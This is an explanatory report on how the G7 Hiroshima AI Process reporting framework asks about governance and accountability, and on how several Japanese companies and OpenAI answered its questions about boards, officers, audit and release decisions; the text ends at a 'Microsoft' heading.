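# Governance and accountability disclosures under the G7 Hiroshima Process reporting framework

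## What is the Hiroshima reporting framework, and how does a report get published?

The Hiroshima reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire about how companies and other organisations manage the risks of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs it at the request of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Each organisation answers in its own words, and the OECD publishes the answers on a public website under the organisation's name. Those that have reported include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and a preparatory school in South Korea.

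The first version of the questionnaire, the 2025 form, had 39 questions in seven sections, one of which covered organisational governance. The OECD replaced it with version 2.0 in late May 2026.

### From a summit to a questionnaire

The G7 leaders began the Hiroshima Process, often shortened to HAIP, at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review of the framework's first year, describes the Process as a response to the rapid spread of generative AI. In October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

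The first four of the Code's 11 actions are to assess and reduce risks throughout development, deal with vulnerabilities and misuse after release, report publicly on what systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. The next three are to adopt and disclose governance and risk management policies, secure models and data, and make AI-generated content identifiable. The last four are to prioritise safety research, apply AI to problems in areas such as climate and health, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

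The G7 asked organisations to follow the Code's actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It also promised to propose monitoring tools to help organisations stay accountable, and this promise led to the questionnaire.

In an annex to the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, G7 ministers undertook to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Code. Their stated aims were to foster accountability and to learn whether the Code has any effect. The monitoring would cover only organisations that volunteered.

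The OECD then drafted a questionnaire with advice from a task force. *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, published by the OECD, lists 17 task force members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI. Several members therefore helped shape questions they later answered, though Meta and Mistral AI did not submit reports in 2025.

Twenty organisations from 10 countries then tested the draft in a pilot from 9 July to 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). (The G7 ministers' October statement, quoted in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, gives the start date as 19 July.) The participants included AI developers, start-ups, academic bodies and firms specialising in AI compliance and auditing. Afterwards the OECD set out to shorten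 the text, remove overlap with other reporting schemes, build an online form and create a brand for participating organisations.

The finished framework opened on 7 February 2025. In its launch announcement, the OECD promised "comparable information" on companies' risk management and named 13 companies that had pledged to report by 15 April. Twelve were in the first batch, though a few reported some days late. The thirteenth, Amazon, has a report dated 31 October.

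### What Action 5 asks for

The governance questions come mainly from the Code's fifth action, which opens with "Develop, implement and disclose AI governance and risk management policies". Under this action, organisations should set up "accountability and governance processes to identify, assess, prevent, and address risks", covering the whole life of a system where feasible. They should also update their policies regularly and train staff in their duties. The G7 expects them to disclose both the policies and the organisational mechanisms for carrying them out.

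Action 5 is much vaguer about who should hold the responsibility. It does not mention a board, a chief executive, a named officer or an auditor. Action 1 does call for independent external testing, but of AI systems rather than of how a company makes its decisions. Either a committee of mid-level engineers or a board committee backed by an outside auditor could satisfy the wording of Action 5.

Nor did the G7 define "governance" or "accountability" in the Code. An invented case may help.

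*Governance* is the structures and rules by which a company makes decisions. For example, suppose tests show that a company's new model gives amateurs real help with breaking into computer networks. The product team proposes releasing it with a filter that blocks such requests, the head of safety reviews the test results and can object, and the chief executive approves the release. Written rules specify which test results trigger this procedure and what happens when the product team and the head of safety disagree.

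Three months later, somebody gets round the filter and shuts down a hospital's computers. *Accountability* is about who must answer for the release, to whom, and with what consequence. There is accountability if the chief executive has to explain the decision to the company's directors, who can cut the chief executive's pay or appoint someone else. If five people approved the release and none of them has to explain it to anyone, the company had governance with very little accountability.

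Managers decided on the release, and the directors supervised them, either as a full board or through a committee. This supervision is called *board oversight*. How useful it is depends on details such as whether the directors saw the test results before or after the release, and whether they heard from the head of safety or only from the chief executive.

*Assurance* comes from someone not involved in the decisions, such as an internal audit team or an outside firm. They pull the records of the last ten releases and check that the tests took place and that the head of safety reviewed each release.

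A company can disclose any one of these and skip the rest. For example, it may truthfully report that "a cross-functional committee reviews high-risk models before release." That is a governance disclosure, but readers still would not know who is accountable for a bad release, what the board saw, or whether anyone checked.

### From the online form to the public website

Under the OECD's rules for the 2025 form, an organisation had to be in a jurisdiction that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative), or that adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles that governments sign up to. The rules set no minimum for an organisation's size or the capability of its models, and organisations that only deploy advanced AI could also report. The questionnaire is therefore open to a much wider range of organisations than the Code, which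 addresses developers of "the most advanced AI systems". The organisations that reported include Google and three firms with fewer than ten employees.

The organisation then fills in the online form. Before the launch, the OECD (2025) prepared a sample report for a fictional "ExampleCompany", with placeholder Latin text for the answers. The report begins with the organisation's name, the activity it is reporting on, a web address and the reporting period, followed by the seven sections. Nearly every question has a free-text answer, but one, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, is answered "Yes". The report also has space for further comments and attached documents.

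Organisations prepare their answers in very different ways. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, most of whom had drafted the answers themselves. They found that some companies mostly rearranged material they had already published. Others had to collect new information internally, and several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate the departments involved.

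The form had no length limit. Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages and Anthropic's at 10. Organisations must answer every question, but they can give little detail. Several wrote "not applicable" to multiple questions, and about a third of the reports relied on referring back to their own earlier answers. For example, in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answered "Yes" when asked whether and how it draws on independent outside experts, and referred the reader to its earlier answer on testing, which is detailed.

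On submitting, the organisation must attest that the information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, then verify three things:

- the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction;
- every question has an answer;
- the links and other supporting materials open.

They do not assess the substance, although the OECD can request supporting information, which it will not publish. The OECD then posts the full report on its website.

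An organisation that commits to the Code and completes the form also gets its name and logo on a page for what the OECD calls the HAIP Brand. The OECD says that a listing neither endorses the organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code. The OECD has not judged the practices, and nobody has checked them against the Code, so a customer or regulator can infer from the logo only that the organisation answered the questions, not that its answers are good or true.

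The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand page if it is in an ineligible location, goes more than a year without a new report, or fails to respond to a request for further submissions, or if conduct or information turns out not to match its report.

The launch announcement said organisations were "welcome" to update their reports annually, while the OECD's rules for the 2025 form require them to complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months. But by the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had no second report in the OECD's public list. The list still carried their 2025 reports.

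### How many organisations reported in 2025

Published accounts of the first round give 19, 20, 24 or 25 reports. Each count is correct for some date or purpose, and the OECD's dated list shows why they differ.

| Date of latest report | Total | Newly added |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 19 | The first batch |
| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital |
| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA |
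| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys |

The dates that the OECD labels as publication dates probably record when each organisation submitted its report, because the earliest is 15 February 2025 and the OECD released the first reports together in April. Ema and colleagues date that release to the end of April, and *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also gives April, but Bogen and colleagues put it at the beginning of May.

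The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced a first batch of 19 reports, though its list has 20 entries because Rakuten appears twice. The twentieth report came from TELUS Digital in May, and four more followed in October and November, bringing the total to the 24 that Bogen and colleagues studied. Japanese organisations wrote nine of these, American organisations seven, and Canadian and German organisations two each. The other four came from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen of the 24 came from organisations with at least 250 employees.

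The OECD's introductory page for version 2.0, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, mistakenly says that its 2025 study analysed all 25 reports from the initial round. The total of 25 is correct for the year, but only 20 reports existed when the study came out in September 2025. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito) gives the number as 20 in its abstract. Amazon's report came too late to be included, so the study leaves out one of the largest AI companies.

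## What did the 2025 form ask about governance and accountability?

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is the 2025 form as a Word document, for organisations that want to draft their answers before entering them online. It has seven sections:

1. risk identification and evaluation (eight questions)
2. risk management and information security (eight)
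3. transparency reporting on advanced AI systems (five)
4. organisational governance, incident management and transparency (eight)
5. content authentication and provenance, meaning ways to show that AI produced something (two)
6. research and investment to advance safety and reduce societal risks (four)
7. advancing human and global interests (four)

The form has 39 questions, but many of them combine several questions under one letter, and the document contains 60 question marks. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete, which is three to four minutes per question mark.

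### Section 4, question by question

Question 4a begins, "How has AI risk management been embedded in your organization's governance framework?" It then asks when and in what circumstances the organisation updates its policies.

A thorough answer would say which people and committees review a risky release, who makes the decision, and who supervises them. But a company could also write, "AI risk is part of our company-wide risk management process, and we review our policies every year." That covers both halves of the question without mentioning any person or committee. The invented company in the previous section, where the head of safety could object to a release but the chief executive decided, could truthfully give the same answer.

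Question 4a is still better than its predecessor. The first governance question in the pilot version, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), asked which risk management and governance policies an organisation had developed, so a list of documents would answer it. Question 4a asks how risk management fits into the way the organisation runs itself, which at least invites a description of the structure.

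The section's other seven questions cover different matters. The sample answers here are invented, and each is roughly the minimum that would be adequate.

| Question | What it asks | A sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4b | Whether and how the organisation trains relevant staff on its governance policies and risk practices | "Engineers take an online course every year." |
| 4c | Whether and how it communicates its risk management policies to users or the public | A link to a published policy |
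| 4d | Whether and how it keeps internal records of its response to reported incidents | "We log each incident and the fix in a tracking system." |
| 4e | How it shares information about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse | "We belong to an industry information-sharing group." |
| 4f | Whether and how it shares information about incidents with relevant stakeholders, and whether it reports them publicly | "We notify affected customers. We do not publish incident reports." |
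| 4g | How it shares research and best practices on managing risk | A list of papers and conference talks |
| 4h | Whether it uses international standards or best practices for its risk management and governance policies | "Yes." |

Questions 4b and 4h mention governance policies, but 4b is about whether staff know them and 4h is about whether the policies draw on outside standards. Questions 4d, 4e and 4f concern incidents, and 4e and 4f overlap so much that one answer could cover both.

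Only the first half of 4a asks how risk management fits into an organisation's governance. A company could answer 4b to 4h in detail without saying who is in charge of risk. Incident records matter for accountability because it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an unrecorded failure, but 4d does not ask who reads the records, and 4f does not ask who decides whether to tell the public.

### Related questions in other sections

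Question 1f comes closest to asking about assurance. It asks whether and how the organisation uses "external independent expertise" to identify and assess risks, and whether outsiders can report risks, incidents or vulnerabilities to it. But these experts examine the AI system. For example, they might test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon without checking whether the company followed its own procedure when it released the model.

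Question 1e has three parts. The first covers the measures an organisation uses to evaluate risks and the limitations of those measures. The second asks whether its channels for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents are open to "a diverse set of stakeholders", and the third asks whether it rewards people for responsibly disclosing problems. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find security flaws, would satisfy the third part. Open reporting channels help accountability because outsiders can raise problems the company has missed or would rather ignore. "Stakeholders" could include employees, but no question asks whether employees can raise concerns about their own company without putting their jobs at risk.

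Question 2g covers information security in five numbered parts. The fourth asks how often the organisation reviews its security measures but not who reviews them, so an organisation whose security team reviews its own work can still answer satisfactorily. The fifth asks whether the organisation has a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it). Such a programme is a form of control over staff, but it has little to do with whether senior managers are accountable for their decisions.

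Two more questions relate to the decision to release a model, but neither asks who makes it. Question 1c asks how the organisation tests a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", and 2b asks how test results inform what it does about risks.

### What the form does not ask

The 2025 form leaves out at least seven things a reader would want to know to work out who is responsible for AI risk at a company.

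| Governance item | Does the form ask? | Closest question |
|---|---|---|
| A named person who owns the risk | No | 4a, on the governance framework |
| Who can approve or stop a release | No | 1c and 2b, on testing |
| An escalation path, meaning who must hear about a serious problem, and when | No | 4d, on incident records |
| Whether safety staff are independent of product teams | No | 1f, on outside experts |
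| Board oversight | No | 4a |
| Internal audit | No | 2g, on the frequency of security reviews |
| Consequences for people who break the rules | No | 4b, on training |

The 2025 form did not ask about boards, and neither did the pilot form. Action 5 of the Code does not mention boards either. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has a tick-box for board oversight.

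The 2025 form also dropped some of the Code's language. In the pilot, the OECD printed the text of Action 5, including its reference to "accountability and governance processes", above the governance questions. The 2025 form gives only the numbers of the relevant actions in its section headings, and none of its questions contain the words "accountability", "executive", "committee" or "audit".

A company could still volunteer any of the seven items, most naturally under 4a. Because the form did not ask about boards, a company's failure to mention its board is weak evidence that the board has no role. Companies with an impressive board committee also had more reason to bring up the subject than companies without one. Counting the reports that mention a board therefore gives a poor estimate of how many boards oversee AI risk.

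The organisations that tested the pilot do not seem to have objected to these gaps. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), which summarises their feedback, lists "comprehensive coverage of AI governance topics" among the strengths they cited most often. None of the requested improvements it lists concerns boards, decision rights or audit, probably because organisations that expected to fill in the form had little reason to ask for harder questions.

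### Two faults in the drafting

Eighteen of the 39 questions open in a way that allows a yes or no, such as "Does your organization". All but one of them come with a text box, and 4b, 4c, 4d and 4f add "If so, how?" But 4h does not, so a company can answer it completely with "Yes". Bogen and colleagues make the same criticism of the form. They found that questions like "Does your organization do X?" produced little detail, and that the problem was worse for questions about accountability and risk, where companies wrote little about how they assign responsibility.

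Many of the "how" questions have the opposite problem, because they assume that the organisation already does what they ask about. Question 4g asks how an organisation shares its research and best practices, and 4a asks how it has embedded risk management. An organisation that has done neither would have to contradict the premise of both questions to answer honestly.

Questions can be written so that "no" is an ordinary answer, as in a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The Institute asked whether a formal, written policy required the company to notify outside authorities if safety tests showed a model to be above the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk. The first option was "No policy". The second was a duty to tell a regulator, and the third added a public statement once this would not worsen security risks. Companies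 could also choose "Other" and explain.

Question 4f is much looser. It asks whether an organisation shares information about incidents "as appropriate" with "relevant other stakeholders", so a company that once told one business partner about one incident could truthfully answer "Yes". The survey question covers test results rather than incidents, but its wording would be easy to adapt.

The second fault is that the OECD combined several questions into one. In question 1f, for example, it asks about outside experts and then about third-party reports. OpenAI answered by referring to its account of testing, which covers the experts. Its information on third-party reports is in its answer to 1e, so a reader who followed the reference would not find it.

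Question 2g is the extreme case, with eight questions that share a single answer in the OECD's sample report. A company could write three paragraphs about encryption and nothing about insider threats. Readers would not know whether the company had no programme for detecting insider threats, chose not to disclose one, or overlooked the question. The Secretariat would probably still accept the submission, since it does not assess the substance.

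Question 4a has the same fault. It combines the form's only question on governance structure with one about updating policies in a single answer box, so a company can write mostly about its annual policy review.

Much of this packing probably goes back to the pilot, where 14 of the 20 participating organisations wanted the OECD to consolidate repetitive questions, according to the G7 Italian Presidency. The pilot had 53 numbered questions, so the 2025 form looks much shorter, but part of the reduction came from putting separate questions under one letter. The pilot had separate yes-or-no questions on whether the organisation reported incident information publicly and whether it had an insider threat programme. In the 2025 form, the first is the last sentence of 4f and the second is the last part of 2g. A company without an insider threat programme would have had to tick "No" in the pilot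 but could leave the subject out in 2025.

Other requests from the pilot had less effect. Twelve organisations wanted clearer instructions, including word limits and examples, and nine wanted explanations of ambiguous terms such as "advanced AI systems" and "significant incidents". The 2025 questionnaire has no word limits, model answers or definitions. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed after the first reports came out said the intent of some questions was unclear and that they did not know how much detail to give.

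### The case for open questions

The OECD had to write one form for very different organisations. Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions lists Microsoft alongside Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees. A firm of that size is unlikely to have an internal audit department, a board committee on risk or a safety team separate from its product team, so it would mostly answer "not applicable" to detailed questions about them.

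Organisations also differ in what they do with AI. Some train models, others build products on other organisations' models, and consultancies advise clients. TELUS Digital marked several sections of the 2025 form as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Bogen and colleagues argue that open questions let each organisation take part meaningfully, while a uniform format might be "irrelevant, impossible, or misleading" for some of them. They also warn that asking for too much detail could discourage organisations from reporting, especially smaller ones. This is a serious concern because reporting is voluntary.

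Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed defended the form's vagueness. They said it let more organisations take part, and that the broad term "advanced AI systems" left room for newer developments such as AI agents and improved small models. Others found the vagueness a problem because they were unsure whether to describe a specific model or the whole company's policies. Writing in the trade press, Hersey (2025, *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*) attributed the wide variation between reports partly to the unstructured form.

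These are good reasons for using text boxes and letting organisations decide how much to write, but weaker reasons for leaving out whole subjects. An open-ended question such as "Who can stop a release?" works for an organisation of any size. The consultancy could answer "the founder", and Google could describe a committee.

A question about boards would have been only slightly harder to write, since some small organisations do not have one. The OECD could have asked what role, if any, the board plays in decisions about AI risk, and an organisation without a board could have said so in one line. The form already uses similar wording elsewhere. Question 2c asks when testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all", and 5a asks what mechanisms, "if any", let users know that they are dealing with an AI system.

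## What did the first reports, taken together, say about governance?

Only five of the 24 organisations that had reported by late November 2025 are frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The other 19 include telecoms operators, IT contractors, business software companies and consultancies. General statements about the reports therefore mostly describe companies that do not train the most capable models.

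### Who reported

The nine Japanese reports in Bogen and colleagues' table come from three telecoms companies (NTT, KDDI and SoftBank), three large technology groups (Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi), the online retailer Rakuten, and two specialist AI companies, Preferred Networks and ABEJA. The seven American reports come from the five frontier developers, the business software company Salesforce, and West Lake, a research and education service with fewer than ten employees.

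Canada's two reports come from one corporate group, TELUS and its subsidiary TELUS Digital. No organization from France, Italy or the United Kingdom reported in 2025, although all three belong to the G7.

Eighteen organisations had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. The reports therefore provide a lot of information about large companies, a little about very small ones, and none about those with 10 to 49 employees.

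The organisations also wrote in different roles. Bogen and colleagues count eight that wrote mainly as developers of AI, six that wrote mainly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), and ten that mixed the two or took some other approach. A good governance answer depends on the role. A developer should be able to explain who approves a new model, while a deployer may have had no say in that approval and should explain who chose the model and who is accountable for its use.

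Reporting was voluntary, and many well-informed organisations did not submit a report, including more than half of the 17 members of the task force that advised on the form.

### What the OECD found

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's study of the first 20 reports, Perset and Fialho Esposito summarised the practices that organisations described under each section of the form. They did not set out to test whether those descriptions were true.

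The fourth of ten summary findings in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* (2025) is that organisations are embedding AI-specific governance in their wider corporate structures, using "dedicated teams, specialised committees, and board-level oversight". They also have incident response plans, work with others in their industry, and show "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures".

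In this summary, the OECD does not say which of the 20 organisations described board oversight, even roughly how many did, or what their boards do.

The governance finding does not cover executive responsibility. Executives are mentioned in the ninth finding, on the benefits of reporting, where several participants said the exercise had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. The OECD rightly presents this as good news, but it also suggests that people at some of these companies were unsure who did what on AI risk until they prepared their reports.

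None of the ten findings covers staff training. On standards, the OECD found that organisations classify risk in ways that broadly align with frameworks such as its own AI Principles and the EU's AI Act, and that they increasingly help to write standards for labelling AI-generated content. Neither point concerns governance standards, the subject of question 4h.

The OECD's wording also implies a trend, although 2025 was the first round and there were no earlier reports to compare it with. The fourth finding is headed "AI governance and incident management efforts are expanding", and the OECD calls the willingness to share lessons "greater". Companies may well have written that their efforts were growing, as would be expected when they report on themselves.

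In its press release on the study, the OECD adds that larger technology firms "tend to have more advanced practices", particularly in assessing risks to society. This is plausible, but larger firms also have more people to write reports, and a study based only on the reports cannot easily separate better practices from better descriptions of them.

### Patterns by type of organisation

Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution (a think tank) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital rights group), went further by comparing different types of organisation. Unlike the OECD, they also surveyed and interviewed people outside the reporting organisations, but their comparison is about the reports themselves.

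Model developers relied on their own published documents, such as safety policies and the system cards that describe a model's tests and limitations. Some wrote at length about their institutional frameworks but were vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers and linked to the details. Bogen and colleagues conclude that companies that face intense scrutiny and have the capacity to say more may give less detail.

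*Enterprise technology companies*, which sell software and computing services to other businesses, documented their procedures thoroughly. They described their dedicated AI safety teams and automated testing, and explained how their practices align with several outside standards.

Telecoms operators and IT services firms mostly placed AI under existing structures, including ethics committees, security rules and legal review. They emphasised hierarchy, coordination between departments and compliance with national rules, and said less about risks specific to AI, such as those from frontier models.

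Smaller developers often gave detailed answers about testing and risk assessment, where they had technical strength, and said little about governance structure. Bogen and colleagues suggest that limited resources and less mature processes may explain this. Some small firms produced reports resembling audits that cited many standards, apparently to look more mature than their size would suggest. Others mixed real content with advertising.

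The team also found that most organisations, across these types, described their governance without clearly separating what they already did from what they planned or were piloting.

These patterns are useful but hard to check. Bogen and colleagues list each organisation's size and country but not its type, and they give no counts for the patterns. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all train models and also sell software and computing to businesses, so they could belong to either of the first two groups.

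The uncertainty matters because of the authors' ties, which they disclose. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give general, unrestricted donations to Brookings, and the team studied reports from all three. Joshua Meltzer, one of the ten authors, contributed while a senior fellow at Brookings and had joined Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, by the time of publication. The authors state that the donations did not influence their findings. They also thank Amanda Craig, a senior director at Microsoft, for feedback, and the OECD's press release quotes her praising the framework.

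There is no sign that the donors were treated leniently overall. The passage on model developers is the most critical of the four, and the paper describes most answers as high-level and difficult to verify. However, it describes the enterprise technology companies most favorably, and that group probably includes at least one donor.

### Where the governance answers were

Question 4a, on how AI risk management fits into an organisation's governance, was the obvious place to describe who does what. In their April 2025 reports, NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and KDDI named no officers, committees or departments in their answers to it, though they did name some under other questions.

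| Company | Answer to 4a | People and bodies named elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NTT | AI risk is part of group-wide risk management, with a common checking process | AI risk management office; AI governance liaison meetings (3b) |
| NEC | Published principles and confidential internal rules | Chief Risk Officer and other senior executives (1b) |
| Fujitsu | AI risk is an important management issue, handled as part of corporate governance | External Advisory Committee on AI Ethics; Board of Directors (3b); AI Governance HQ (4b); Chief Quality Officer (4d) |
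| KDDI | Published principles, which the company reviews continuously | Internal auditors; an advisory board of outside experts (1c) |

The four companies said almost nothing about their structures in their answers to 4a. All four disclosed a little more elsewhere, and Fujitsu disclosed considerably more.

NTT comes closest to describing a governance system. The group has one definition of AI risk and sorts uses into three levels: unacceptable, high and limited. It prohibits unacceptable uses, and each service provider in the group bases its own rules on this framework. If a risk assessment finds a systemic risk, specialists in AI risk management and law get involved.

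NTT does not say who assigns the risk levels, or whether the central office can overrule a service provider that calls a risky project "limited". Its report also illustrates the confusion between plans and practice. Under 4b, NTT says it is addressing issues "through the establishment of help desks", which sounds as if they exist. Under 2h, it says it plans to establish a help desk for each project of a certain kind. These may be different help desks, but the reader can't tell.

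**NEC** is the only one of the four to mention a Chief Risk Officer. It says identifying AI risks and keeping the list up to date "involves" this officer, other senior executives and AI experts. That is weaker than saying the officer is responsible for the risks, since being involved could mean only attending a meeting.

NEC also says it uses the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. Business units manage their own risks, risk and compliance specialists oversee them, and internal auditors independently check both. This would be a real accountability structure for AI, but NEC mentions it only when discussing the protection of important information, and describes only the business units' role.

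Its idea of independence is generous, too. Asked about independent external testing, NEC answered that an in-house team, or security specialists from other companies in the group, can do the work if they are separate from the project. Such a team may be very good, but it is not external. (NEC does say that outsiders conduct security assessments of its generative AI.)

Fujitsu treats AI risks as quality issues and manages them through the quality assurance process it uses for its other products. A Chief Quality Officer oversees the quality of its IT systems, including AI. Fujitsu also has an External Advisory Committee on AI Ethics and shares the committee's discussions with its Board of Directors.

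Fujitsu is the only one of the four to mention its directors in its answers on risk, transparency or governance, but it does so in reply to a question about sharing information with stakeholders. It says the directors hear what the committee discussed, and gives the purpose as "transparency for shareholders". It does not say whether they have to approve anything or respond to the committee's advice.

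Although the form does not ask about it, **KDDI** reports that its internal auditors review AI systems during planning. They interview people about their answers to a risk checklist and assess whether the system is appropriate. None of the other three describes auditors reviewing individual AI projects. But a check at the planning stage covers only what a team intends to build, and KDDI does not say that the auditors return once the system is running. If they do, they will be reviewing a project they have already assessed, which could compromise their independence.

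The other answers in section 4 only modestly support the OECD's remark about sharing lessons from failures. Fujitsu says it publishes information such as incident responses on its website. KDDI shares information with public institutions and industry associations. NTT plans to share incident cases at liaison meetings within its group. NEC writes "Not publicly shared" but says it explains problems to the customers concerned.

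The answers on training are similarly uneven. Fujitsu has released an AI ethics course for employees, KDDI teaches staff through an internal programme called KDDI DX University, and NEC refers to "various" web-based and individual programmes. NTT was still working on materials for the whole group. None of the four says what share of relevant staff have completed any training.

In answer to question 4h, Fujitsu cites ISO standards and a European checklist for trustworthy AI, while KDDI cites Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. NEC cites OWASP, which is known for its work on software security, a subject with little bearing on who governs AI risk. NTT lists the Hiroshima Code of Conduct itself, which makes its answer partly circular because the question is about how it applies the Code.

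### Did ordinary corporate structures produce clearer answers?

Large companies have spent decades deciding who handles financial, legal and safety risks, and a company that adds AI to those risks can use the same arrangements. An AI ethics committee set up two years ago has no such history, and outsiders may not know what powers it has.

The four Japanese reports support this only slightly. The most recognisable roles in them are ordinary corporate ones: a Chief Risk Officer, a Chief Quality Officer and internal auditors. Readers have some idea of what these people do and how senior they are, whereas they can't tell how large Fujitsu's "AI Governance HQ" is. But most of that understanding comes from what readers already know about such jobs, because the companies say very little about what these people decide on AI.

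Ordinary governance structures also make it easy to write an empty answer, because a company can point to its general risk system instead of saying anything about AI. KDDI's entire answer to the question of whether it documents its response to incidents was "KDDI has established a risk management system to conduct these processes."

Salesforce gives a clearer account and combines both kinds of structure, with a specialist officer who reports to an ordinary board committee. Its 2025 report describes a Trusted AI Review led by product managers in its Office of Ethical and Humane Use. In *Building a responsible AI future*, an OECD post on the company's practices, Salesforce adds that the head of that office, the Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, meets the board's existing Cybersecurity and Privacy Committee every quarter to review AI priorities.

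Bogen and colleagues suggest that a good answer should cover who has the authority to make decisions in high-risk situations, and the Japanese reports do badly on this. NTT prohibits some uses without saying who enforces the ban. Fujitsu has an ethics check for deciding whether business should go ahead, but does not say who makes the decision. KDDI's auditors assess whether a system is appropriate, but it is unclear whether they can stop it.

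Fujitsu, which sells mainly to companies and public bodies, says that during the contract process it gives customers a "clear indication of the person responsible" for developing and operating the AI system, in as much detail as the customer requires. Its public report does not name those people.

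## What did the leading AI developers say about who is responsible for risk?

Of the five frontier developers, only Microsoft named the executives who lead its work on AI risk. Microsoft and OpenAI described a role for their boards. Google described a council whose decisions influence releases, Amazon described a central team that manages policy, and Anthropic mostly referred readers to its website. None of the five identified the person who makes the final decision to release a model.

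The five reports are all titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, preceded by the company's name. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft submitted theirs on 15 April 2025, Google on 18 April and Amazon on 31 October. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's report at 10 pages, Amazon's at 23, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. The form did not ask about boards, named officers or internal audit, so what the companies wrote about them often appears in answers to other questions.

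### OpenAI

In its answer to 4a, the question on how risk management fits into a company's governance, OpenAI described three bodies:

- a group of senior leaders from across the company, which reviews safety evaluations and safeguards before significant launches and makes recommendations to management;
- the Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors, which has oversight of the company's decisions on managing risk;
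- a Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft established together and which reviews launches "in certain circumstances".

OpenAI said more about its structure under question 4a than any other frontier developer. It says that senior staff advise, management decides and directors supervise. But it does not say who sits in the advisory group, whether the group can block a launch, or in which circumstances the joint board with Microsoft becomes involved. The second half of the question is about when developers update their policies, and OpenAI says only that it does so regularly.

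OpenAI's answer refers to its *Preparedness Framework*, which settles one of these points. Under the framework, the advisory group, called the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board committee oversees those decisions. The report does not say that leadership can reject the group's advice.

If management releases a model against the group's advice, the main check OpenAI describes is the board committee, but the company does not say in the report whether the directors would hear about the disagreement before the launch.

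The report also doesn't make clear what the committee reviews. "Risk management decisions" could mean individual launches or an annual review of how the company handles risk. OpenAI (2025) was more specific in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, where it wrote that the committee, announced in May 2024, oversees major model releases.

The report also leaves some doubt about which version of the company's framework it describes. It refers to the framework several times without a version number or date, and the company published a revised version, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), on the day it submitted the report.

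The Deployment Safety Board is the most intriguing of the three bodies because it could in principle give another company a say over OpenAI's releases. OpenAI gives it only half a sentence in its framework report, and its partner Microsoft does not mention it in its own report, which is twice as long.

Under 2g, on information security, OpenAI says the same board committee oversees its programme for cybersecurity, physical security and insider threats. The company tracks security risks through a process that includes reporting to executives and the board, and an independent third party audits its security measures at least once a year. This is the most complete chain of supervision in the report, but it covers security rather than the decision to release a model.

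Under 2h, OpenAI says it records risks in a register, assigns them to "accountable owners" and tracks them until they are resolved. These owners could be anyone from a vice-president to the engineer fixing a bug, and OpenAI does not say who they answer to.

Escalation gets one word. OpenAI sorts risks into those it can accept, those it must reduce and those above its tolerance, which require "redesign, escalation, or avoidance". It does not say who receives an escalated risk. (In the same answer, it lists "unclear escalation paths" among the risks it looks for in AI systems.)

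OpenAI is the only one of the five to mention internal audit, saying under 4d that its audits include a review of incident records. This is a useful check on how the company responds when something goes wrong, but incident records would not normally show whether the advisory group reviewed a launch, or whether it did so properly.

As for named individuals, chief executive Sam Altman appears once, for launching an education programme at the UN General Assembly.

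### Microsoft

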